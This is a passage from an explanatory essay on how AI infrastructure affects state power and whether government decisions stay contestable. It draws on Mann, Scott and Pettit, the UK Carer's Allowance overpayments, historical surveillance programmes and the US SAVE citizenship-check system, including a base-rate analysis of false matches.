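# State power through AI infrastructure, and whether technical design can keep government decisions open to challenge

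## State power, AI infrastructure and contestable decisions

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help process benefit claims, support police work, run health services and draft documents. A government's AI infrastructure consists of the computing facilities, models, linked data and software platforms that these systems run on. Good infrastructure may help a state pay people what the law promises them. It may also give a small number of officials far more power to watch people and act against them. Lawyers, political theorists and engineers disagree about how serious that danger is and how to contain it. Their proposals range from data-sharing law and contract terms to models that refuse unlawful orders. Most of these disputes are about whether people can still find out what the government decided about them, argue against it and get it changed.

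### Two kinds of state power

State capacity is a government's practical ability to find things out and carry out its decisions. People often call a state "powerful" without saying whether they mean this capacity or despotic power, two meanings that the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished in *The autonomous power of the state*. He used the term infrastructural power for a state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions there. For example, a modern government can assess wages and take income tax at source without the consent of the worker or the worker's neighbours, which Mann notes no state could do before about 1850. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Mann's example is the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head" and gets her way at once. An official who can shut a critic's café over a grudge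 without answering to anyone has a small amount of despotic power.

A state can have a lot of despotic power and little infrastructural power, or the reverse. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he wished with any subject, but had trouble reaching those who lived out of his sight. In a modern democracy, leaders cannot openly kill or expropriate their opponents, but the state can enforce its will almost anywhere within the day. Mann called the democratic combination "bureaucratic". He used "authoritarian" for states with a lot of both kinds of power, a type that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union approached.

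Mann thought people could still be at risk under a state with low despotic power. As a state's infrastructural power grows, it makes more binding rules, and despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, becomes more likely. His example was a secret official decision that somebody does not qualify for a benefit or for citizenship. He also suspected that dictatorships lose some infrastructural power by ruling despotically, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably did. Neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

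### Legibility and scrutability

A government has to know who and where people are before it can act on them. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term "legibility" for how readily a state can read and sort its population. Scott's lead essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* explains it with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work well for them, but several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an injured driver who gives that name to an ambulance dispatcher may bleed to death while the dispatcher works out which one. The state's name, Route 77, makes clear which road is meant.

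Permanent surnames have a similar history, though people welcomed them less. In 1427 Florence tried to record its inhabitants' names, wealth and land. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside. The project failed largely because people had a fair idea of its purpose and dragged their feet. Scott observes that a state needs this kind of mapping both to pay a disability benefit and to watch political enemies. The mapping can also damage what it measures. When France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, peasants built houses with as few as possible, and their health suffered for generations.

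The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo reversed Scott's idea and asked how well the public can read the state. He calls this scrutability, meaning how readily outsiders can understand a government decision and see who is responsible for it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) treats these as separate tests, and a decision can pass one but fail the other. When a minister signs a computer-generated list, for example, the public can see who is responsible for it but not the reasons behind it.

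Caputo argues that scrutability is hard to achieve because the expertise agencies need to govern railways or air pollution also makes their decisions harder for judges, legislators and voters to check. American administrative law responded by demanding records and written reasons. The paperwork grew, but it seems an agency can publish a great deal and still be very hard to follow. For example, a recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air took three years to change one number, required officials to process 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

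### What makes a decision contestable

Understanding a decision does not give people the means to change it. Philip Pettit gives the most useful explanation of why this matters even under a decent government. He and his allies hold that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", an idea philosophers call freedom as non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates it with slaves whose master is kind and mostly leaves them alone. The master's power makes them unfree whether or not he uses it. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, these slaves would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to keep the master in a good mood would become freer still, which Pettit and his allies find absurd. Applied to government, non-domination shifts attention from how often officials misuse a database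 to what would stop them.

In this literature, "arbitrary" power means uncontrolled power, but republicans disagree about what counts as control. Some hold that power stops being arbitrary once effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. Others hold that the people subject to the power must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and orders him not to return them without a day's notice. Bob can refuse to return them that evening without dominating her, because she controls how he uses that power.

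Critics reply that non-domination is an obscure name for being secure against interference. Pettit answers that people with an exceptionally benevolent master have that security too, but they still have a master. A more difficult objection is that a community could regulate life in minute detail through well-known and properly controlled rules, and few people would want to live there. So even perfect control over a government's power does not settle how much power it should have.

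Contestability brings the idea down to the level of a decision. A decision is contestable if people can learn of it, get reasons, challenge it before someone independent and have it changed. That gives a checklist for any system:

- Notice: do people find out that the government made a decision about them, early enough to respond?
- Reasons: do they learn which facts and which rule produced it?
- A record: does evidence survive that someone else could check later, including what any software received and returned?
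- An independent forum: can they take the dispute to someone who does not answer to the office that decided?
- A remedy in time: can that forum undo the decision before the damage becomes permanent?
- A way to change the rule itself: if the same rule is wronging thousands of others, can anyone stop it?

In an individual contest, such as a benefits appeal, one person challenges one decision. This depends mostly on the first five items. In a political contest, people challenge the rule, system or policy behind many decisions, through courts, legislatures, elections, the press or protest. Changing a rule takes this second kind of contest, and a government can be very bad at it even if it handles appeals tolerably well.

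### One appeal, and the rule behind it

Britain's Carer's Allowance goes to people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week, if they earn no more than a weekly limit. A carer who earns a penny over the limit loses the whole week's payment. The Guardian's *Unpaid carer wins overpayment penalty case against DWP* (2025) puts the debt at £4,258.80 for someone who earned £1 a week too much for a year.

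Andrea Tucker worked part-time in a charity shop while caring for her elderly mother. In 2019 she told the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that she was going back to work. She says officials assured her that she would face no penalty if her earnings averaged below the limit over twelve months. In April 2024 DWP demanded £4,600 for 16 breaches over the previous five years. Tucker appealed, and in February 2025 a tribunal judge ruled that averaging her earnings was lawful and that she owed nothing.

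Tucker's individual challenge worked, though not well. Notice came years late, and the reasons depended on internal DWP rules about averaging. But she had her own figures, an independent judge looked at them, and the debt was cancelled ten months after the demand. She was also lucky that her local MP led the Liberal Democrats and raised her case at prime minister's questions the week before the hearing.

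The ruling cleared only Tucker's debt. Liz Sayce, whom the government had asked to investigate, counted 86,900 people with outstanding debts from earning over the limit, some of whom may have claimed fraudulently. In *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, Sayce (2025) blamed the system far more than careless carers. Among other faults, DWP's operational guidance from 2020 was inconsistent with the regulations. Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee had made recommendations on the problem in 2019, but Sayce found that DWP had produced no overarching plan since.

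The government published Sayce's findings in November 2025 and accepted the main recommendations, but DWP kept sending demands. In March 2026, the chair of the Work and Pensions Committee complained in a letter to the minister, *Carers Allowance* (2026), that DWP was pursuing carers under "unlawful and discredited policy guidance". DWP sent 1,400 such demands in January 2026 alone, nearly a year after the tribunal had sided with Tucker, according to *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review* by the claimants' advice site Benefits and Work.

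Political challenge failed for the decade in which the debts built up, but it eventually had some effect. According to DWP's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, the department is now reassessing overpayments from 10 April 2015 to 2 September 2025, and some carers may get refunds.

### Collection, analysis, action

Tucker's dispute was about averaging and did not involve AI, but the process behind such debts has similar steps to ones that recur in government uses of AI. The tax authority, HMRC, collected data on earnings. Analysis of the data produced alerts about possible overpayments, which went to DWP. DWP officials acted on some of the alerts by demanding money back. Sayce found that DWP examined only about half of the alerts between 2019 and 2024.

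If software had worked through the other half, carers might have heard about small overpayments before they grew into large ones. Because the guidance was wrong, they might also have received many more wrongful demands. Cheaper analysis speeds up the whole process, from collecting data to acting on it, whether or not the rule being applied is lawful.

The AI infrastructure behind an official's screen includes semiconductors, data centres, cloud services, energy systems, data and supply chains, which Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes as AI's material base. Drawing on infrastructure studies, Herrera says a tool has become infrastructure when others organise their work around it, they need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. By this test, a platform that holds a benefits office's case files,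 runs the model and issues the payments would be infrastructure, while a chatbot that drafts the office's letters probably would not. Whoever controls such a platform, which may well be an outside supplier, can influence what the government is able to do.

### How much governments use AI

The US federal government's published inventory of its AI uses, updated on 13 April 2026, lists 3,611. Agencies class 445 of them as high-impact, which roughly means that AI output is the principal basis for a decision with legal or material consequences for someone. Veterans Affairs reports 215 of the high-impact uses, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

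Sources disagree on how fast reported federal AI use grew in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%. They differ because Government Executive uses a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply a total of about 2,130. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had changed its reporting, not its actual use. Without NASA, the total would still have grown by about 1,000.

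The total of 3,611 is also a poor guide to how many systems are running, because it includes plans and retired projects. Only 1,818 are in operation or on trial. The list leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which are already the most secretive parts of government, and AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB), does not require agencies to list every use of off-the-shelf commercial products individually.

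Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test for "high-impact" AI is "extremely narrow". Most consequential AI informs a human who then decides, so an agency can argue that the human's judgment was the principal basis. Agencies put 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact in a separate category for those "determined not to be". Brookings also found that more than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies do acknowledge as high-impact lack some of the required information about safeguards, which covers testing, monitoring and appeals. An outsider can therefore learn that a system exists without learning how to challenge its output.

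The Canadian government published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lists over 400 AI systems across more than 40 institutions. The Canadian register counts systems while the American inventory counts uses, so their totals are only roughly comparable.

### Where the disagreement starts

Some people worry that states can do too little. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) points out that a state may hold formal authority but lack the technical means to use it, while large technology companies make consequential decisions about jobs, credit and public services with little democratic mandate. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty needs a strong state and a strong society that grow together. They call a state that lacks real capacity a "Paper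 Leviathan" and give Colombia as their example. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to score twelve countries and mostly reproduced the book's classification, including middling scores for Colombia. This is weak confirmation because the model's training text very likely included discussion of the book. Even without it, the basic point holds, because a state needs capacity to run tribunals, keep records, give written reasons and reach the decisions that claimants might contest.

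Others fear what a capable state will do once it no longer needs its citizens' cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states became responsive partly because they depended on people for labour, taxes and military service, and that AI could weaken that dependence. Mann thought dictatorships lost reach in exchange for despotic control. If AI does weaken the state's dependence on people, that loss might shrink or disappear. This forecast is contestable, but it explains why low despotic power today does not reassure everybody.

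The remedies also differ. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* sees AI as a chance to make services more responsive and base policy on better evidence, which suggests redirecting state power towards those ends. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would rather shrink that power. Its *Misalignment by design* argues that AI sharply cuts the cost of monitoring and classifying people, that a government with this capacity will face immense pressure to use it, and that such systems should therefore never become established. Caputo wants to keep the capacity but make it easier to inspect, through documentation and audits of the AI systems that agencies use.

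The Carer's Allowance affair raises problems for shrinking the state, redirecting it and opening its decisions to inspection. A smaller state would send fewer wrongful demands, but the same benefit paid £3.7 billion to 903,000 carers in 2023/24, most of whom had no such trouble. Redirecting the state assumes that somebody outside the department can make it change, which in this case took about ten years. By November 2025, Sayce's account of the faulty guidance was public and ministers had accepted it, yet DWP still sent out its January demands. Caputo concedes that scrutability is only a precondition for accountability.

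## Earlier fears about bureaucracies, data banks and surveillance

DWP's persistence would probably not have surprised the German sociologist Max Weber, who wrote about bureaucracy in the early twentieth century. He thought any ruler, whether a king, a parliament or the voters, was like an amateur facing an expert when dealing with trained officials. Frederick the Great issued decrees abolishing serfdom in Prussia, but his officials did not carry them out. Bismarck spent years making his ministers completely dependent on him, then retired and was surprised to find that they carried on calmly without him.

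For a century before the current fears about AI in government, people had similar fears about officials, registers and computers. Some of the dangers were real, others never occurred, and what limited them often had little to do with law.

### Officials who obstruct and officials who obey

Weber thought officials could defy the people they were supposed to serve, partly by keeping secrets. He regarded the "official secret" as bureaucracy's own invention, and thought officials preferred a poorly informed parliament.

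Max Weber also thought officials could be too obedient. He saw a single official as a cog who can neither start nor stop the machine, while anyone who gains control of the machine can use it. In his view, an invading army only has to replace the top officials. The rest keep working because the whole population, including the invader, needs them to.

Weber argued that officials do not necessarily become more powerful as the state comes to depend on them. He pointed out that slaves were also indispensable in societies where free men despised work, yet they did not hold power.

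In the United States, presidents have complained more about obstruction. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the real limit on presidents has always been practical, not constitutional. Civil servants can delay, misread guidance or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein thinks this friction may help protect Americans from tyranny. It also keeps bad practices in place, as the carers found.

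### Population records in wartime

The German occupation of the Netherlands in 1940 largely fit Weber's remark about invaders. The government fled to London, and most of the civil service stayed at work. The Dutch had an unusually thorough population register, to which an official named Lentz had added personal index cards before the war. Identity cards followed. DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0* connects Lentz's work to the ambition of Methorst, the director of the national statistics office, to use statistics to plan and "improve" the population.

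The occupiers adapted this system to register Jews and Roma, which helped them find and arrest both groups. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* puts the death rate among Dutch Jews at 73%, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. It refers readers to Seltzer and Anderson's *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), a study of how population data systems have contributed to human rights abuses.

The gap between countries also reflects factors other than the records. The Netherlands had a Nazi civilian administration, while Belgium had a military one, and the Netherlands was flat and crowded, with few places to hide. The register made deportation easier, but it is unclear how many of the extra deaths it accounts for.

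A few people obstructed the use of these records. In March 1943 Dutch resistance fighters attacked the Amsterdam registry and destroyed part of its card files. In France, René Carmille, an army officer and punch-card expert who ran the national statistics service, sabotaged the processing of data on Jews. The writer Timandra Harkness credits the sabotage with saving lives. Carmille died in Dachau. He and Lentz held rather similar jobs, so whether the occupier could use the records depended a good deal on who ran the system.

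In the United States, the country's own government used census data against residents. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped the army plan the removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast. The counts named nobody, so the bureau could say it had kept individual answers confidential. In March 1942, Congress suspended that confidentiality for the duration of the war. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson published evidence in 2007 that the bureau had also given the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington, D.C., area in 1943.

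In 1968 Herman Miller, head of the bureau's Population Division, defended its record by saying that there had "not been a single scandal" over misuse of census records. There had been no scandal, but the public did not yet know that the bureau had released the names 25 years earlier, and would not hear about it for almost another 40 years.

### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, did what later critics of data banks feared, mostly without computers. The BStU, the archive that keeps its files, counts 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial informers by 1988, together about one East German in sixty. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives lower figures for the 1980s, about 85,000 staff and 142,000 informers.

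Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi chose them, generally turned volunteers away and very rarely had to force anyone. Their reports could cost a student a university place or a worker a promotion, and relatives of dissidents often got into trouble as well. The reports officially did not exist, so a student who lost a place because of one could hardly appeal.

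Lichter and colleagues studied whether this damaged people's trust in one another after the Stasi had gone. The Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already unhappy, so simply comparing places with many and few informers would mislead. They instead used differences at district borders. East Germany ran almost everything from Berlin, but the Stasi let its district offices decide how to cover their own territory, so the number of informers per head could jump at a border while most other policies stayed the same.

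The researchers compared neighbouring counties on either side of these borders. To remove each county's peculiarities, they predicted its density of informers from the average for the other counties in its district, and used that prediction in place of the actual figure. They then used a household survey that ran to 2010 to follow people who had lived in these counties just before the Berlin Wall fell.

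An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, a little over a third of the average, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. It also cut monthly income by €84 and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People answered the trust questions in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi closed. Lichter and colleagues again reported lasting losses of trust in the 2021 journal version.

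The effect on trust is modest. The method also assumes that nothing else important changed at the district borders, which is plausible but not certain, since the regime tried to group some industries by district when it drew the borders in 1952. The researchers controlled for this grouping.

The study's implications for databases are less clear. The Stasi got people to betray their friends, and the estimate includes the effect of that method. A network of cameras might do less harm to trust between neighbours, or more to trust in the state.

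Surveillance did not save the East German regime. Citizens occupied the Stasi's offices in Erfurt on 4 December 1989 and stormed its Berlin headquarters the following month, but staff had already destroyed many of the files.

### The National Data Center

The American argument about data banks began with a request from economists. In April 1965 a committee under Richard Ruggles of Yale reported that twenty federal statistical agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often could not find out what data existed, let alone use it. The committee proposed a national data center to preserve the data and make it available. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) recounts what happened next, drawing largely on government archives.

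Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, supported the proposal but thought that putting the tapes in one building would achieve little. Researchers needed to match records with one another, but matching was also the dangerous part. Connecting a tax record with a school record requires information that identifies the same person in both, and a file with that information can be used to compile a dossier on someone as well as a statistical table.

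Congress held four sets of hearings in 1966 and 1967, which Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) describes as dominated by fear of the state. Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House subcommittee on invasion of privacy, accepted that nobody was planning dossiers but worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". History News Network's *The End of Privacy Began in the 1960s* points out that civil rights leaders and student activists had a more immediate reason to worry, because the FBI was already watching them.

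The proposal's supporters handled this badly. Dunn had barely mentioned privacy in his report because he assumed everyone took its protection for granted, and he later called this "a gigantic oversight". After the first hearings, he told colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had caused the row.

The center's supporters had some good arguments. Dunn said a statistical system produces totals and averages, while an intelligence system produces facts about named people, and that there would be little temptation to turn the first into the second. Ruggles added that putting files in one place can protect people where scattered agencies have been abusing them. This is plausible, since one center with strict rules is easier to inspect than hundreds of offices with none. But neither argument addressed Gallagher's point about later governments. Raymond Bowman, the official who drafted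 a bill for the center, admitted he was unsure how to build privacy safeguards into it.

By 1967 the Budget Bureau had promised to store only samples and summaries and to exclude investigative files, but these promises came too late to save the plan. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended waiting until someone had worked out the technical protections, and by 1970 the government had stopped working on the plan. It failed even though, according to *Americans on File*, a newspaper report from May 1968, five government reports had favoured it in two years.

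The center would probably have struggled anyway. In January 1967 the Census Bureau told its advisers that, given the state of the records and of computers, matching most of the government's statistical records was impossible and matching the rest would be very expensive.

Data banks also survived the center's defeat. A Senate survey had found that agencies already held more than three billion records on individuals, and Gallagher himself complained in 1970 that many "slightly less ambitious versions" had gone ahead. *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) argues that others filled the gap left by the missing national system.

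### Secret files and the laws of the 1970s

One of the data banks that Gallagher complained about belonged to the Army, which had been keeping files on civilian protesters. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, had just revealed this in a magazine article. Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee then spent four years trying to count the government's data banks and found 858 of them, with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. Some agencies did not reply, and Ervin complained that getting information out of others was "like pulling teeth".

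Meanwhile the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) had asked a committee to consider what rules computerised records needed. Its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, set out five principles, and privacy laws in many countries still build on them:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what their record contains and how the organisation uses it.
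- People must be able to stop information they gave for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend their record.
- Organisations must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

The third principle is an early form of purpose limitation. Together, the principles would help someone whose record is wrong or whose data have been used for another purpose. They would do much less for Andrea Tucker, whose trouble came from how DWP applied the earnings rule to her figures. The committee also decided against an independent agency to enforce the principles, so people would mostly have to enforce them themselves, in court.

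Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974. Ervin's Senate bill included a privacy board, but the final law created only a temporary study commission. Congress now wanted to keep records scattered, an arrangement that had annoyed Ruggles and Dunn. The Senate committee held that dividing executive power among departments makes government more accountable, and that national data banks without legal guarantees would tend to defeat this purpose.

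The worst abuses came out in 1975 and 1976, when a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters over twenty years and built a computerised index of about 1.5 million names from them. The National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. The FBI had tried to break up lawful political groups and ruin Martin Luther King, and at one point had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. Agencies that Congress barely supervised were already compiling secret indexes of Americans while Congress was worrying about what an economists' data center might become.

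In *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, Holt recalls Church's warning that if such technology escaped the law, the country would cross "the abyss from which there is no return". Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get a court order before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Rozenshtein credits the Church reforms with putting real constraints on executive surveillance.

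Ordinary agencies kept combining their files. In 1977 HEW, the department that had commissioned the five principles, began comparing welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find people wrongly claiming benefits. Congress chose to regulate this kind of matching rather than ban it, in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Twenty years after the defeat of the National Data Center, Congress was still legislating against the idea, and it added that nothing in the Act authorised "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals" across federal agencies.

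### Total Information Awareness

By 2002 the technical obstacles had shrunk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA set up a programme called Total Information Awareness. Its researchers wanted to search government and commercial records, such as travel, payments and communications, for patterns that might reveal terrorists preparing an attack. John Poindexter, whose conviction over the 1980s Iran-Contra affair had been overturned on appeal, ran the programme. Its logo, an eye on top of a pyramid looking over the globe, was a poor way to introduce the idea to the public.

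Critics feared the programme would search everybody's life without prior suspicion. In February 2003 Congress restricted its funding and demanded a report on it. DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, but that September Congress cut off its funds and closed Poindexter's office.

Despite the cancellation, Congress allowed work on some of the tools to continue under a classified annex to the budget, but only for use in military operations abroad or in foreign intelligence against people who were not US citizens. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of the main projects had moved, under new names, to a research group based at NSA headquarters. The original programme's research on privacy protection did not continue. The technology therefore went on developing out of public view, though with legal limits on its use.

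### Which brakes were law and which were accidents

These systems worked more slowly because watching people took a lot of labour, files about them were in separate places, and orders had to pass through people who could refuse, delay or leak them.

The cost of labour limited surveillance almost entirely by accident, since nobody passed a law to make surveillance expensive. The Stasi shows that a determined state can bear this cost, but it is very high. At the East German ratio, the United States today would need more than five million staff and informers, while its whole federal government employs nearly three million people. If surveillance gets cheap enough, this limit will fail without any court or legislature repealing anything.

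Government files were also separate by accident at first. Agencies bought different machines, recorded things in different ways and were jealous of one another. In this case, though, Congress acted before those barriers disappeared. In 1967 the Census Bureau called most matching impossible, so a law would have had little to prevent. By 1988 agencies were matching files routinely, and rules were in place, though with many exceptions.

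Whether an official refuses an order depends on both law and character. Carmille sabotaged his own punch cards although no statute required it, and no statute would have stopped Lentz. But officials are freer to object when they are hard to fire, and American law protects them less than it used to. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a ninety-year-old rule that let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo notes that a separate change the same year created a class of career posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will, without the usual procedures or appeals. Handing the work to software could remove the official who might have objected.

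### Were the alarms exaggerated?

A sceptic can make a decent case from this history that the fears were exaggerated. In 1966 newspapers called a statistics project "entirely totalitarian", but no totalitarian state followed. Denmark has given every resident a number in a central register since 1968 and uses these numbers across government, yet it remains one of the freest countries in the world. Caution about reusing records also costs money. When the Census Bureau used existing administrative records for small businesses in its 1982 economic and agriculture censuses, it saved close to $70 million and spared the businesses four million questionnaires.

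Denmark is good evidence that joined records do not by themselves produce tyranny. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a government turns hostile, since the Dutch register had also been harmless until 1940. The lack of scandals proved little, as Miller's remark about census records shows. Most of the abuses the Church Committee found had gone on for years without public scandal.

The fear that a single federal computer would hold a dossier on every American by the 1970s did not come true, partly because Congress defeated the proposed data center and partly because the technology of the time could not have done it. The fear may still have been reasonable, since nobody saw what a later president would have done with the center.

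Domestic spying by the intelligence agencies offers better evidence that reform prevented abuses, because the agencies had the means and the motive to spy and were already doing it. But exposure curbed much of the spying before any new law was passed. The FBI ended its programme against political groups in April 1971, weeks after burglars stole files from one of its Pennsylvania offices and sent them to newspapers. The NSA stopped collecting telegrams in May 1975, while Church's committee was investigating.

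The 1978 surveillance law made it harder to resume such surveillance, and for more than twenty years the government seems largely to have obeyed it. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders the law required. In March 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department refused to certify part of the programme as lawful and prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to change it. The public learned of the programme in December 2005, after officials talked to the New York Times.

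## Joining government records, and the laws that keep them apart

Ordinary agencies, not intelligence services, hold most government records on people, which they collected to pay pensions, assess taxes or process immigration papers. Since 2025 the US government has been joining many of these records. Opponents have sued under privacy laws from the 1970s and 1980s and won several rulings, but some of the sharing has gone ahead.

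Data consolidation means joining different agencies' records so that officials can search or analyse them together. Agencies can keep their own files and connect them, so consolidation does not require the single giant computer that people feared in the 1960s.

### How separate files become one system

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a well-documented example. Congress created it in 1986 so that benefit offices could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for help. For nearly forty years it mostly searched DHS's own immigration records, one person at a time. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into a tool that can check the citizenship of almost any American. The most detailed account of the new version is a federal judge's ruling against it, *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department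 of Homeland Security* (Sooknanan, 2026).

To join two sets of records, an agency starts with an identifier that appears in both. The old SAVE needed a number issued by DHS, such as an alien registration number, which most people born in the United States do not have. Nearly everyone has a Social Security number, and many Americans give its last four digits when they register to vote. The new SAVE accepts either the full number or those four digits, along with a name and date of birth.

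Software then has to match the voter to the right record, which can easily go wrong when people share a name, change their surname or mistype a date. When an election office submits a voter's details, DHS passes them to the Social Security Administration (SSA), which compares them with its master file. SSA reports separately whether the Social Security number, name and date of birth match. It also reports a citizenship code, the state or country of birth, any alien registration number on file and whether the person has died.

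The election official sees only a web page. Behind it, software called a common search layer sends one query to several databases and collects the answers. If SSA's reply suggests that a voter may not be a citizen and a DHS number is available, SAVE automatically queries other federal systems, and a person reviews the results. Otherwise, the automated search stops after SSA's reply. The official gets an answer such as "U.S. Citizen" or an instruction to resubmit with more information.

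The old system took one name at a time. Now a state can upload its whole voter roll as a spreadsheet in a single bulk query. An official who has to type in each name usually needs some reason to pick that person, while a bulk query covers everyone on the roll, suspected or not.

SSA recorded citizenship when people applied for a number, and it does not require them to report that they have since become citizens, because the change often makes no difference to their benefits. The citizenship code was good enough for running pensions, but it is now also used as evidence about people's right to vote.

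A state's query can also add to DHS's records on a voter. The D.C. Circuit explains in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that if a state submits only the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number and SSA finds a match, SSA sends DHS the full nine-digit number for DHS's own records.

### Rare cases and false matches

Even a very accurate check can be wrong about most of the people it flags if it searches a large population for something rare. In a hypothetical example, a state checks 10 million registered voters, of whom 0.1% are noncitizens. The check is right 99% of the time for citizens and noncitizens alike.

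| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncitizens | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Citizens | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| All voters | 109,800 | 9,890,200 | 10,000,000 |

About 91% of the people flagged are citizens. The 1% error rate applies to nearly ten million citizens, while there are only ten thousand noncitizens to find. More generally, let *p* be the share of voters who are noncitizens, *s* the share of noncitizens the check catches and *f* the share of citizens it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who are citizens is then:

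*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

Flagging every noncitizen would barely change the share of people on the list who are noncitizens. To raise that share to half, the state would have to reduce wrong flags to about one citizen in a thousand.

SAVE flags far fewer people than this imaginary check. According to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), SAVE has checked more than 65 million voters across 26 states since May 2025 and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. Even if every flagged voter were a citizen, SAVE would have wrongly flagged less than 0.05% of the voters it checked, so the 91% figure is not a suitable estimate for SAVE.

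Some of the flags are wrong, though. Officials in Travis County, Texas, investigated 97 flagged voters and found that at least 10%, and probably up to 21%, were citizens, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026). Another count for the county, which Texas did not dispute in court, was 25%. If the rest of the country resembled Travis County, the 28,635 flags would include between about 2,900 and 7,200 citizens, though one county is weak evidence for a national estimate.

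These mistakes mostly affect naturalised citizens. Someone who got a Social Security number as an immigrant and later became a citizen may still be listed as a noncitizen in SSA's file, while someone born in the United States is unlikely to have this problem. An error rate averaged over the whole electorate therefore greatly understates the risk to naturalised citizens.

Inconclusive results also cause trouble, because under DHS's standard agreement, election offices are to ask the voter for proof of citizenship whenever SAVE returns anything other than "U.S. citizen". The harm from a wrong flag depends largely on what the office does next. If it checks its own files first, it may find that the voter has already proved citizenship and not need to contact them.

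### Purpose limitation and its exceptions

Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another without new legal authority. It protects people from unexpected uses of their data. It also helps the agency that collects the data, because people are more willing to tell a tax office the truth if they trust it not to pass their answers to the police.

In the US, the Privacy Act of 1974 bars a federal agency from disclosing a person's record to anyone else, including another agency, without that person's consent. The most important exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record.

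An agency creates a routine use by publishing it in a System of Records Notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The agency must publish a notice whenever it sets up or changes a set of personal records, and the notice must describe whom the records cover, what they contain, who may receive them and how people can see and contest their own entry. The agency must publish any new use at least thirty days in advance and let the public comment.

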